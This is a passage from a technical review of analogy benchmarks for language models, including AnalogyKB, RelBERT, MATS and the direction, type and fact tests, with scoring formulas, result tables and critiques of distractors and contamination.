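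The 97% also doesn't measure how many of the analogies would make good test items. The annotators judged complete analogies, so they had no reason to reject "Spain is to Portugal as Germany is to Poland", although Germany's other neighbours would be equally correct answers. Anyone who builds a test from AnalogyKB still has to check for other right answers and for facts that have changed.

### Training on 10,000 items

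Yuan and colleagues next used AnalogyKB to train RoBERTa-large, a masked language model similar to BERT. They made 10,000 multiple-choice items, half from direct analogies and half from looser ones. Each item had a question pair and four options, and the three wrong options came from relations not analogous to the question's. They then trained the model a little further on example questions from the six tests used to evaluate it.

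Two of the tests were multiple-choice versions of the Google set and BATS, and a third used questions from the SAT. UNIT 2 and UNIT 4 come from a website for learning English. Petersen and van der Plas say the questions there were meant for roughly ages 9 to 18. The sixth test, *E-KAR* (2022), uses questions from China's civil service exams.

| Test | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-large trained on AnalogyKB |
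|---|---|---|
| E-KAR | 46.7% | 53.4% |
| BATS | 78.2% | 90.9% |
| UNIT 2 | 46.1% | 87.3% |
| UNIT 4 | 40.0% | 76.2% |
| Google | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| SAT | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| Average | 59.9% | 77.4% |

People averaged 78.9% in earlier studies. Almost three quarters of the model's improvement came from UNIT 2 and UNIT 4, which mostly test vocabulary. The Google set, which includes many capital cities, had almost no room for improvement.

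Training on AnalogyKB also did little by itself. Without the example questions from the tests, the trained model averaged 61%, about the same as a model that had seen only the example questions. The large gain came from combining the two. Adding the example questions raised accuracy on UNIT 2 from 50% to 87%, although only 24 of them came from that test. So few questions can't have taught the model much vocabulary or many facts. More likely, they helped it apply what it had learned from AnalogyKB to the new questions.

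Yuan and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on other sets of 10,000 items to see which features of the data mattered:

- **Unchecked items.** The researchers skipped the filtering, and about 63% of the items turned out not to be analogies. The average was 58.1%, slightly worse than with no AnalogyKB training at all.
- **Direct analogies only.** The average was 72%. The looser analogies therefore accounted for about 5 points of the gain, mostly on UNIT 2 and UNIT 4. They made practically no difference on BATS or the Google set.
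- **Random pairs.** Each item had five unrelated pairs, with one of the options marked as the answer. The average fell to 30%, close to guessing.

The random-pair control shows that the multiple-choice format alone did not produce the improvement. It is weaker evidence of what the model learned from the real items, because training on arbitrary answers could damage any model, and the control's score of 30% is far below the 59.9% that RoBERTa-large reached without this training.

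The distractors in the real items also allow a shortcut. If the question pair is Tim Cook and Apple, and one option pairs a politician with a country while the others pair rivers with cities or songs with albums, a model can pick the only option that begins with a person, without using any information about people's jobs. Shuffling the pairs within each relation, as Fournier and colleagues did for word vectors, would be a more informative control.

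Another comparison suggests that the model learned something more general than facts. When Yuan and colleagues used only items from Wikidata, accuracy on UNIT 2 still rose from 46% to 76%, and the average over all six tests reached 73%. Knowing who runs which company doesn't help with schoolchildren's vocabulary questions, but practice in comparing two pairs might help, whether the model compares their relations or just their types.

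### Models with added entity knowledge

If these tests mainly measured factual knowledge, models with more of it should do better. Yuan and colleagues tested two such models, ERNIE and LUKE, which learn separate representations for words and entities. ERNIE builds on BERT and LUKE on RoBERTa, so the table lists each beside a model from its own family. None of the four had been trained on AnalogyKB.

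| Test | BERT-large | ERNIE | RoBERTa-large | LUKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-KAR | 36.6% | 40.8% | 46.7% | 40.5% |
| BATS | 70.1% | 82.5% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| UNIT 2 | 32.9% | 34.2% | 46.1% | 34.6% |
| UNIT 4 | 34.5% | 36.8% | 40.0% | 39.1% |
| Google | 90.4% | 82.4% | 96.9% | 88.4% |
| SAT | 41.3% | 34.9% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Average | 51.0% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 52.6% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that entity knowledge doesn't improve analogy recognition. That is true of the average scores, at least compared with RoBERTa-large, but both models with added entity knowledge beat RoBERTa-large on BATS. The added knowledge may have helped with the encyclopedic relations in BATS, but it is impossible to tell without separate scores for each group of relations. Both models did worse than RoBERTa-large on the Google set, which also depends heavily on facts.

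E-KAR requires a lot of knowledge, but these models had no consistent advantage on it. ERNIE beat BERT-large, while LUKE did worse than RoBERTa-large. Better representations of companies and cities won't necessarily help with much of the knowledge E-KAR requires, such as the fact that the gravity of both the Moon and the Sun causes tides, or that "husband" is not a job.

The test format is a simpler reason why extra facts might not help. Each option in a recognition test contains both members of its pair, so the solver sees both "Paris" and "France" and only has to work out how they are related. This supports the view that the tests measure something besides facts. But ERNIE and LUKE also differ from the other models in their training methods and data, so the comparison can't show how much the added knowledge contributed.

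### When the model has to supply the answer

Facts matter more when the model has to produce the fourth term itself. Yuan and colleagues trained T5-large to do this on a million items from AnalogyKB. Annotators judged its answers to 100 questions from each test. Accuracy rose from 45% to 95% on the Google set and from 38% to 80% on BATS.

These gains could come partly from learning the tested facts. AnalogyKB contains both pairs of 98.5% of the items in the Google set and 78% of those in BATS. The researchers made sure that no test question appeared in the training data, but the pairs in a question could still appear there in other combinations, as with WiQueen.

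For larger models, the researchers instead searched AnalogyKB for the eight analogies most similar to each question and put them in the prompt. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 96% to 100% on the Google set and from 84% to 96% on BATS. Eight examples written by people raised its BATS score only to 88%. Similar analogies often share words with the question, so some of the examples may have contained the answer.

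AnalogyKB helped much less on SCAN, a set of 449 metaphors and scientific analogies, such as the comparison of argument to war. Only 2.7% of SCAN's items have both pairs in AnalogyKB. Training on AnalogyKB raised BERT's accuracy on SCAN from 0.9% to 6.2%, and retrieved examples raised InstructGPT's from 3.3% to 15.3%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since an answer on SCAN is correct only if it matches the listed word, while human judges accept any answer that makes sense.

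### What ranking by fame does to a knowledge test

Yuan and colleagues ranked pairs by popularity because people usually explain unfamiliar things by comparing them with familiar ones. This suits a collection meant to teach or illustrate analogies, but it inflates scores in a knowledge test.

Suppose a relation has 1,000 pairs, and a model gets 90 of the 100 most viewed right and 270 of the other 900. It gets 36% of all the pairs right, but it would score 90% on a test that used only the top 100. Such a test can also hide differences between models, because two models that both get the famous facts right will have similar scores even if one gets far more of the obscure facts right.

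Famous pairs also make it easier for a model to take shortcuts, because names like Tim Cook and Apple appear together in many more texts than the names of an obscure manager and a small company.

*Benchmark Profiling* (2025) takes the opposite approach and measures recall with four-choice questions about Wikidata entities that rarely come up. It tests analogies separately, with items like "bird is to nest as bee is to ?". Separating the two makes sense because a test of reasoning needs facts that nearly every model has learned. A model may fail an analogy about an obscure manager because it never learned about the company. That is much less likely with Tim Cook and Apple, so failing that analogy is stronger evidence of a problem with reasoning. AnalogyKB's ranking therefore suits tests of reasoning better than tests of knowledge.

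### A test of 15,000 questions

Wijesiriwardene and colleagues (2024) used AnalogyKB to build a test of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives one pair, such as oxygen and gas, and the model has to choose another with the same relation, such as aluminium and metal. They compared plain prompts with prompts that added solved examples, facts from knowledge databases, or targeted hints about the relation. The hints helped more than the examples or the database facts, which suggests that identifying the relation was part of the difficulty. The best accuracy was still only 55%.

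That score is weak evidence about current models. Liu and colleagues gave newer models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, a different set of analogies to complete, with no hints. Raters scored 1,869 answers that only the models had given, and 217 of them were rated higher than the best human answer to the same question. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to ?", the models' "shock" got 6.38 out of 7, while the best human answer, "chaos", got 5.62. Ratings of free answers can't be converted into a multiple-choice score, but they make it doubtful that these models would still get only 55%.

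Later tests have used AnalogyKB's pairs more strictly. Das and Balke (2025) wrote questions in which every option is plausible, and *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) first filtered its items by each model's existing knowledge.

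## Scoring language models on multiple-choice analogies

A model that only predicts words doesn't choose between options, which is one reason Yuan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on analogy questions before testing it. Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV*, tested BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa without that training. They turned each option into a complete sentence and took the most plausible sentence as the model's answer, as BEAR later did for single facts.

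The researchers used the SAT questions, UNIT 2, UNIT 4, and their own multiple-choice versions of the Google set and BATS. Each question gives one pair of words, and the model must choose which of three to five other pairs has the most similar relation. For example, one SAT question gives "word : language" and offers "paint : portrait", "poetry : rhythm", "note : music", "tale : story" and "week : year". The answer is "note : music", because notes make up music in the way that words make up a language, while weeks make up a year in a different way.

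### From a pair of words to a score

The simplest template turns the right option into "word is to language as note is to music". The score is the sentence's perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For a sentence x of m tokens,

$$f(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})\Big)$$

The model's answer is the option with the lowest perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. This works for GPT-2, but for BERT and RoBERTa the researchers used pseudo-perplexity, which uses each token's probability given all the other tokens, much as BEAR does.

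Perplexity has an obvious weakness. An option made of common words can get a low perplexity whatever the question is. Ushio and colleagues therefore also tried a score that corrects for answers that are likely anyway:

$$r = \log P(d \mid a,b,c) - \alpha \log P(d \mid a,b)$$

The first term measures how well d fits after the other three words. The second measures how likely d is regardless of c, and α sets the size of the correction. The researchers estimated both probabilities from the perplexities of sentences, including ones that pair the first word of one option with the second word of another.

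The table shows the calculation for two of the options, using invented numbers. Each of the other seven words has an assumed probability of 0.1 in both sentences, and α is set to 0.4.

| | week : year | note : music |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the third word | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Probability of the fourth word, given the other three | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 12.7 | 13.9 |
| Probability of the fourth word, regardless of the third | 0.4 | 0.1 |
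| Corrected score (higher is better) | −0.14 | 0.23 |

Ranking by perplexity selects "week : year" because its words are more probable. The corrected score selects "note : music" because "note" makes "music" much more likely.

This correction rarely worked as intended. The researchers tried values of α from −0.4 to 0.4 and kept the one that did best on a small set of validation questions. In 10 of the 15 combinations of model and test, they kept −0.4, which turns the penalty into a bonus for words that are likely anyway. In the example, this bonus would favour "week : year" even more strongly. A third score, which starts from the perplexity of the whole sentence and adjusts separately for c and d, did best overall.

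### Valid and invalid orders

Four words can stand in 24 orders, and a true analogy stays true in eight of them. If "word is to language as note is to music" holds, so do "note is to music as word is to language" and "word is to note as language is to music". The other 16 orders break it, as in "word is to language as music is to note". Ushio and colleagues used this to define an analogical proportion score:

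$$AP = A(\text{scores of the 8 valid orders}) - \beta \, A'(\text{scores of the 16 invalid orders})$$

A and A′ are each the mean, the maximum, the minimum or the score of one chosen order, and β ranges from 0 to 1. Words that are merely associated should make the invalid orders look plausible too, so subtracting the second term should remove some of the advantage they get from that association. By default, β is 0 and only the original order counts, so the score is based on perplexity alone.

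### Which models beat static embeddings

The table compares the default settings with the third score after tuning. For static embeddings, the predicted answer is the option whose vector offset has the highest cosine similarity to the offset of the question pair.

| Model | Average | Google | BATS | SAT | UNIT 4 | UNIT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, default | 48.4% | 80.8% | 61.5% | 32.9% | 34.0% | 32.9% |
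| BERT, tuned | 56.9% | 88.8% | 67.9% | 41.8% | 41.2% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2, default | 53.2% | 80.4% | 63.5% | 35.9% | 44.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-2, tuned | 66.7% | 95.2% | 81.2% | 56.7% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| RoBERTa, default | 60.2% | 90.8% | 69.7% | 42.4% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa, tuned | 68.2% | 93.6% | 78.4% | 53.4% | 57.4% | 58.3% |
| word2vec | 55.8% | 93.2% | 63.8% | 41.8% | 39.6% | 40.4% |
| GloVe | 59.8% | 96.0% | 68.7% | 47.8% | 39.8% | 46.5% |
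| fastText | 60.0% | 96.6% | 72.0% | 47.8% | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Guessing | 23.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 24.2% | 23.6% |

After tuning, GPT-2 and RoBERTa beat all three static embeddings on every test except the Google set. Without tuning, only RoBERTa kept up with fastText on average. Even after tuning, BERT scored lower on average than fastText and GloVe, although it scored slightly higher than both on UNIT 4. On the full SAT set, a 2005 method that counts the phrases in which two words occur together scored 56.4%. GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, scored 53.7% without example questions.

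BERT's weak results depend partly on how it is scored. On the Google set, it got 81% when the researchers scored sentences with the default settings. It got 28%, barely better than guessing, when they used the difference between its vectors for the two words of a pair, as with static embeddings.

The settings also mattered as much as the choice of model. Tuning raised GPT-2's SAT accuracy by 21 points, more than the gap between any two models under the default settings. But the search covered more than 150,000 combinations of settings, and the validation sets had only 24 to 199 questions, so some combinations will do well on the smallest sets by luck. Tuning the corrected score lowered accuracy on the test questions in three cases, and GPT-2's accuracy on UNIT 2 fell from 44.7% to 37.7%. The best template varied by model and test. Under the third score, five of the six templates, including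 "She explained to him that ...", were best for at least one combination of model and test.

### Answering without the question

Ushio and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores the question pair and picks the option whose two words occur together in Wikipedia most often relative to chance. It got 57% on the Google set and 43% on BATS, compared with 25% for guessing. The rule beats guessing because some of the distractors pair unrelated words. For "Paris : France", the distractors would be pairs like "Rome : Oslo", "Germany : Canada" and "Argentina : peso", and the first two are random pairs of cities and countries.

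In another check, they hid one word of every option. Tuned BERT still scored 62% or 63% on BATS, depending on which word was hidden, compared with 68% when both words were visible. On the Google set, its score fell from 89% to 72% or 64%. BERT can therefore achieve most of its BATS score without information about how the two words of an option are related. It may instead be choosing answers by the visible word's type or its similarity to the words in the question.

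Some of the errors are also debatable. RoBERTa did not pick the listed answer for "beautiful : pretty", but both "terrible : bad" and "brave : valiant" are pairs of near-synonyms.

### RelBERT and one vector per pair

Scoring sentences requires many choices, and an analogy test would be simpler if the model produced one vector for each word pair. Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2021), in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, trained RoBERTa to do this and called the result RelBERT. Its input is a sentence containing both words, such as "Today, I finally discovered the relation between Paris and France", followed by a blank, and its output vectors are averaged. The chosen answer is the option whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the question pair's vector.

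The training data came from a 2012 collection of 79 relations between ordinary words, such as part and whole, cause and effect, or opposites. People had rated the prototypicality of each pair, meaning how typical it is of its relation. The researchers used the ten most typical pairs of each relation as good examples and the ten least typical as bad ones. Training then pulled together the vectors of pairs with the same relation and pushed other pairs away. In the version of Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2023), in *RelBERT*, the quantity to minimise for a pair a and another pair p with the same relation is

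$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_n e^{\cos(a,n)/\tau}}$$

where n runs over pairs with other relations and τ is 0.5. Suppose a is "barista : coffee" and p is "baker : bread", with a cosine of 0.8, and two unrelated pairs have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with a. The fraction is then 0.62 and the loss 0.48. The loss shrinks as "baker : bread" moves closer and the other two pairs move away.

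The 2021 version of RelBERT scored 70.6% on SAT, 66.2% on UNIT 2 and 65.3% on UNIT 4, well above the best tuned scores in the table, and needed no validation questions from those tests. It probably learned little about particular relations from so few examples. Ushio and colleagues removed from the training data all pairs like "flower : daisy", in which one word names a kind of the other. A small classifier could still recognise that relation from RelBERT's vectors about as well as before. The classifier had its own labelled examples, but the vectors must already have contained the information.

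RelBERT's advantage over fastText was mostly in vocabulary. On the lexicographic relations in BATS, the larger 2023 version of RelBERT scored 72.4% and fastText scored 34.0%. On the encyclopedic relations, which depend most on facts, RelBERT scored 71.3% and fastText scored 71.6%.

### Relations between named entities

Ushio and colleagues also built two tests from facts about people, places and organisations. The first uses T-REX, a collection of Wikidata triples matched with sentences from the introductions of Wikipedia articles. They chose it over Wikidata itself because facts in an introduction are more likely to be well known. They merged relations that meant the same thing, dropped vague ones such as "is in", and removed entities that occurred fewer than five times. The test has 183 questions, including one that matches "Washington : Federalist Party" with "Nelson Mandela : ANC".

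The second test uses NELL, a database that a program compiled from web pages, and has 600 questions on six relations. One of them matches two American football teams with their coaches.

The training and test portions of each collection cover different relations. The researchers trained the standard RelBERT models only on the 2012 data, which has no named entities. In a separate comparison, they trained the smaller RelBERT on the training portion of either T-REX or NELL instead, then evaluated each version on both tests.

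| Model | NELL (7 options) | T-REX (48 options on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 14.3% | 2.1% |
| fastText | 59.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-3 | 37.8% | 20.7% |
| Flan-UL2 | 53.8% | 36.1% |
| Smaller RelBERT | 62.0% | 66.7% |
| Larger RelBERT | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| Smaller RelBERT, trained on NELL | 82.5% | 69.9% |
| Smaller RelBERT, trained on T-REX | 72.2% | 83.6% |

GPT-3 and Flan-UL2, a Google model, were tested with a single template, and the option with the lowest perplexity counted as the answer. Their scores are probably too low, given how much tuning helped GPT-2.

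RelBERT did surprisingly well on named entities after training only on ordinary words. Its scores show that it can tell the tested relations apart, but they are little evidence of whether it knows the facts. One distractor reverses the right answer ("ANC : Nelson Mandela"), and the others come from different relations. No option pairs Mandela with the wrong party, so a model can identify the answer from the types of the two names, as it can in AnalogyKB's training items.

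The gains from training on T-REX or NELL also carried over from one collection to the other, so the gains can't come only from learning the facts or the style of one source. But training on T-REX instead of the 2012 data lowered accuracy on SAT from 59.9% to 46.8% and on the Google set from 89.2% to 75.0%.

The NELL and T-REX scores are rather unstable. When the researchers changed only the number of pairs that RelBERT processed together during training, accuracy ranged from 62% to 78% on NELL and from 58% to 69% on T-REX. The gap of about two points between the smaller and larger RelBERT on T-REX is therefore too small to show that either model is better.

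### MATS and the human scores

Mickus, Calò and colleagues (2023), in *„Mann“ is to “Donna” as「国王」is to « Reine »*, returned to questions that leave the fourth term open instead of offering choices. Their test, MATS, adapts the 40 relations of BATS to Dutch, French, German, Italian, Mandarin and Spanish. Translators replaced whatever did not fit, so the French version has départements and their capitals in place of British cities and counties. The Mandarin version has no inflection section. Like BATS, MATS accepts any of the listed answers when a question has more than one.

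Two trained linguists per language answered three questions for each relation. The researchers tested static embeddings with the usual offset rule. For mBERT, they put the three given words into a sentence with a blank at the end. The table shows accuracy on the encyclopedic relations. The English version is BATS itself.

| Language | Linguists | fastText | word2vec | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
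| English | 72% | 20.7% | 17.6% | 39.2% |
| German | 62% | 13.8% | 21.6% | 20.3% |
| Spanish | 77% | 19.4% | 18.1% | 19.4% |
| French | 70% | 21.0% | 8.3% | 26.7% |
| Italian | 75% | 21.6% | 21.5% | 29.4% |
| Dutch | 67% | 13.3% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| Mandarin | 62% | 31.7% | not tested | 1.2% |

Even the linguists, some of whom looked terms up, missed about a third of these questions, and the two linguists for each language gave the same answer only about half the time. A model can therefore score 70% because some questions have several reasonable answers, not because it lacks knowledge, and judging its score against 100% will underrate it.

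mBERT did better than fastText on these relations in most of the European languages, but it had some help, because the number of blanks revealed how many pieces the answer had. This didn't save it in Mandarin, probably because mBERT splits Chinese into single characters and has to get every one right. Over all relations, fastText beat mBERT in every language except Mandarin, where vectors extracted from mBERT did best. fastText's lead came mostly from grammar.

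The wording again made a large difference, so a single template is a poor basis for judging what mBERT knows. Two German templates with the same meaning gave 19.0% and 8.2% on the encyclopedic relations, and mBERT's answers to the same question matched only 5.7% of the time across all relations. The mBERT scores in the table come from templates with quotation marks around each word. Without the marks, the English score falls from 39.2% to 34.2%.

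### Newer models

OpenAI's interface gave no perplexities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so Ushio and colleagues had to ask these chat models to choose from a numbered list. GPT-4 got 62.5% on SAT with one wording and 79.6%, the best score in the study, with another. The larger RelBERT scored 73.3%, between the two. Perplexity worked better than asking for Flan-T5, another Google model, which got 52.4% by perplexity and 35.8% when it had to pick from a list.

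*Solving Hard Analogy Questions with Relation Embedding Chains* (2023) found that GPT-4 tended to do best on the questions easy for RelBERT, especially on SAT and UNIT 4. This suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the questions rather than the method.

Offsets remain a poor measure of the knowledge in newer models. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024) applied the offset rule to word vectors from Llama 2, a Google embedding model and an OpenAI one. The vectors scored between 5.5% and 11.8% on the encyclopedic relations in BATS. With LRCos, which learns from many pairs, they scored between 17.6% and 40.4%, so the low scores again come partly from the rule.

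In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) removed the options from the SAT questions. They counted an answer as correct if the listed word was among the model's five most likely words. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 52.7% and GPT-2 scored 19.8%. These figures are not comparable with multiple-choice scores.

The researchers then changed the model's internal activity while it answered by adding a vector that represented the relation. To build this vector, they trained vectors for 118 relations on other word pairs and combined them according to how well each relation fitted the question's first pair. SAT accuracy rose for all four models tested, with no change to the models' weights. At least some of the original failures therefore came from difficulty inferring or applying the relation, rather than from a missing word or fact.

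None of these results covers the strongest models of 2026. Petersen and colleagues note that only the Google set and BATS are widely used to test analogies in language models. The multiple-choice Google set was already useless for ranking good models in 2021, when fastText scored 97%. BATS also leaves little room for improvement, since Yuan and colleagues got RoBERTa to 91% with some training. SAT, UNIT 2 and UNIT 4 still distinguished between models in 2023, but GPT-4's best SAT score suggests that current models may be close to the maximum. Their training text is also likely to include old exam questions and a public website.

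NELL and T-REX leave less room for improvement than the standard RelBERT scores suggest, because the smaller RelBERT scored above 80% on each after training on other relations from the same collection. In 2023, SCAN and a test built from ConceptNet left the most room, with the larger RelBERT scoring 27.2% and 47.5% respectively. Both have many options per question, averaging 74 for SCAN and 17 for ConceptNet. They are the most likely of these sets to distinguish between current models, though a low score may partly reflect the number of options rather than missing knowledge.

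## Testing direction, type and the specific fact separately

In the multiple-choice tests that Ushio and colleagues used, a distractor can differ from the right answer in several ways at once, so the score doesn't show which difference a model detected. Rezaee and Camacho-Collados used the 40 relations in BATS to make a separate test for each difference. The table shows their distractors for the pair "Paris : France", with "Rome : Italy" as a right answer.

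| Test | Distractor | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Italy : Rome | the country comes first |
| Type | Rome : Tokyo, or Italy : Japan | two capitals, or two countries |
| Fact | Rome : France, or Paris : Italy | a capital with the wrong country |

A solver can reject the distractors in the direction and type tests just by knowing that Rome is a city and Italy is a country. Only the fact test requires knowing which country Rome is in.

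### A trained classifier and an untrained choice

Rezaee and Camacho-Collados ran each test in two settings. In the trained setting, RoBERTa reads a sentence containing all four words, and a small neural network uses RoBERTa's vectors for them to judge whether the analogy is true or false. The researchers trained this classifier on half of a relation's pairs and tested it on the other half. Each half has 25 pairs, which gives 25 × 24 = 600 true items for testing, plus 600 false ones. Because the test pairs are new, the classifier can't learn the facts it will need from training, though it can learn which types of word go where.

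In the untrained setting, the model gets the question pair, the correct option and a distractor. Its answer is the option that makes the more plausible sentence, as measured by pseudo-perplexity. Random guessing scores 50% in both settings.

The table shows average accuracy on the ten encyclopedic relations. RelBERT and fastText use their own vectors for the words or pairs instead of a sentence.

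| Setting | Model | Direction | Type | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | RoBERTa-base | 96.7% | 90.3% | 58.3% |
| Trained | RoBERTa-large | 98.5% | 94.4% | 62.5% |
| Trained | RelBERT | 98.7% | 97.4% | 72.4% |
| Trained | fastText | 99.7% | 95.9% | 62.0% |
| Untrained | RoBERTa-base | 89.3% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| Untrained | RoBERTa-large | 90.6% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| Untrained | RelBERT | 93.2% | 87.3% | 63.6% |
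| Untrained | fastText | 92.4% | 81.2% | 58.1% |

With training, every model did very well on direction and type but much worse on the fact. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, an accuracy of 62.5% means it knows only a quarter of them. RoBERTa-large was 17 points ahead of fastText without training, but barely ahead with it.

Rezaee and Camacho-Collados conclude that language models are extremely accurate on direction and type. For type, this is true only of the trained classifiers. Untrained RoBERTa-large did no better on type than on the specific fact, and it scored 7 points below fastText on type.

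### What the classifier learns from its training pairs

The trained classifier's high scores on direction and type are weak evidence of what RoBERTa knows about relations. Like the classifier in LRCos, it can learn to recognise capitals without learning which country each belongs to, and recognising capitals is enough to do well on both tests.

*Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) reports that classifiers trained on static word vectors to recognise pairs such as "cat : animal" mostly learned which words are likely to name a category, whatever the other word was. They accepted mismatched pairs such as "banana : animal" about 94% as often as true ones. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the use of linear classifiers, which add up the evidence from each word separately and never compare the two words.

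Rezaee and Camacho-Collados used a nonlinear classifier, and RoBERTa's vector for each word can reflect the other three words, so the classifier could in principle learn to compare them. But 25 pairs are not many to learn from, and some of the errors on the fact test may come from the classifier rather than RoBERTa. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) prefer to prompt the model directly because a trained classifier has its own parameters, so its score reflects both the classifier and the model under study.

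The results for exact synonyms suggest that the classifier picked up patterns unrelated to the relation. Reversing "sofa : couch" gives "couch : sofa", which is equally valid, so a classifier that used only the relation should score 50% on the direction test, but this one scored 70%. It had probably learned something about the words BATS tends to list first, such as how common they are.

The direction test may also be little more than an easier type test. In *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2023) excluded relations like "native language" from their direction test, because only a person can have a native language, so the types alone reveal the order. Most of the encyclopedic relations in BATS have this problem. Rezaee and Camacho-Collados argue that types can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier did better on direction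 than on type even when the two words were of similar kinds, such as parts and wholes (92% on direction, 78% on type). But a reversed pair like "Italy : Rome" has a word of the wrong type in both positions, while "Rome : Tokyo" has only one, so a classifier that checks each position separately has two chances to catch the reversed pair.

### Why the untrained score is higher

RoBERTa-large did better on the fact test without training (74.9%) than with it (62.5%), partly because the test without training asked it to choose between two options, while the test with training asked it to judge one option as true or false. Guessing scores 50% on both, but choosing is easier because the model only has to score the right option higher than the wrong one. A true/false judgement also needs a good cut-off.

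A standard formula from psychology gives the size of this effect. If a model's evidence for true and false items follows two bell curves of equal width, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\text{accuracy when choosing} = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy when judging})\big)$$

An accuracy of 62.5% when judging corresponds to 67% when choosing, so the format explains less than half of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the classifier failing to extract information that RoBERTa has.

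Training doesn't always lower the score. In *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave BERT, GPT-2 and T5 questions from BATS with four options. Classifiers trained on the models' vectors scored 41% to 51%, while the models scored 25% to 35% when asked to name the right option. But Ushio and colleagues had already obtained 62% from BERT on BATS without training, by comparing the plausibility of sentences. The models' low scores therefore probably reflect how Zhao and colleagues asked the question.

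The fact test has a flaw that may lower the untrained scores. Its distractors reuse a word from the question, as in "Paris is to France as Rome is to France." Pseudo-perplexity is computed by hiding each word in turn and having the model predict it, and "France" is easier to predict when the sentence contains it twice. This makes the wrong option look more plausible than it should.

Repetition can also mislead the offset rule. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and these cosines:

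| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| A capital and its own country | 0.6 |
| France and Italy | 0.6 |
| Paris and Rome | 0.5 |
| A capital and the other country | 0.4 |

The offset from Paris to France then has a cosine of 0.51 with the offset from Rome to France, but 0.38 with the offset from Rome to Italy. The rule picks the wrong option because the first two offsets both end at France, even though each capital is closer to its own country. fastText's 58.1% may therefore underestimate what its vectors contain.

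A model can choose "Rome : Italy" over "Rome : France" by association alone, which would support "Milan : Italy" just as well. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, tested eight language models for this shortcut on Dutch analogies written for children, and found that the models could solve many of the items from the third word alone. The test of the specific fact shows whether a model connects Rome with Italy, but not whether it knows that Rome is the capital.

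### Results for each relation

The next table shows the trained RoBERTa-large classifier's accuracy on each encyclopedic relation. An asterisk marks the relations that Rezaee and Camacho-Collados identify as having several right answers.

| Relation | Direction | Type | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 99.2% | 90.9% | 77.9% |
| Male and female words | 95.9% | 90.0% | 73.9% |
| Person and nationality | 100% | 99.2% | 68.2% |
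| Country and language | 100% | 98.7% | 67.3% |
| Person and occupation | 100% | 99.4% | 64.3% |
| British city and county | 100% | 95.4% | 59.5% |
| Animal and young* | 96.8% | 89.8% | 55.6% |
| Thing and colour* | 100% | 98.7% | 52.9% |
| Animal and sound* | 98.9% | 90.9% | 52.7% |
| Animal and shelter* | 96.8% | 90.7% | 51.7% |

Capitals are again the easiest facts. The classifier scored close to chance on the four relations marked with an asterisk, but many of their distractors may be true. For example, a random swap in the pair "blood : red" can produce "apple : red", which the test counts as false though it is true.

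Rezaee and Camacho-Collados recalculated the averages without the relations that have several right answers or work in both directions. They report 68.5% on the specific fact, compared with 98.2% on direction and 95.6% on type. The 68.5% is the mean for the six remaining encyclopedic relations, although they call all three figures overall averages. The mean on the specific fact for all 26 remaining relations is higher, at about 89%, because the other 20 concern word forms, such as "student" and "students", and the classifier scored high on those.

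Even the six relations can produce distractors that are true, because many countries share a language and many famous people share a nationality or an occupation. For the question pair "Peru : Spanish", "Bolivia : Spanish" counts as a distractor because the definition only requires a different country. The paper doesn't mention removing such cases. Capitals don't have this problem, so 77.9% is the best single figure for the fact test, though it depends on only 25 test pairs.

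### The word-frequency check

The classifier might fail on some pairs because RoBERTa rarely saw the words in training. To check this, Rezaee and Camacho-Collados counted how often each word occurs in Wikipedia and a collection of books, both part of RoBERTa's training text. They measured each pair's frequency as the harmonic mean of its two counts, which depends mostly on the rarer word. For counts of 1,000,000 and 1,000, the harmonic mean is about 2,000.

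For each relation, they then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is sensitive to any difference between two distributions, to compare the frequencies of the pairs in items the classifier got right with those in items it got wrong. The difference was not significant (p > 0.05) for more than two thirds of the relations. It was clearest for male and female words and for comparative adjectives, such as "strong" and "stronger".

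This result makes word frequency an unlikely explanation for most errors within BATS, but it provides little evidence about obscure facts, because Gladkova and colleagues avoided rare words when they compiled BATS. The check also counted each word separately, while how often two words appear together probably matters more for the fact test. "Rome" and "Italy" could both be common without ever appearing in the same sentence.

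### Other data and newer models

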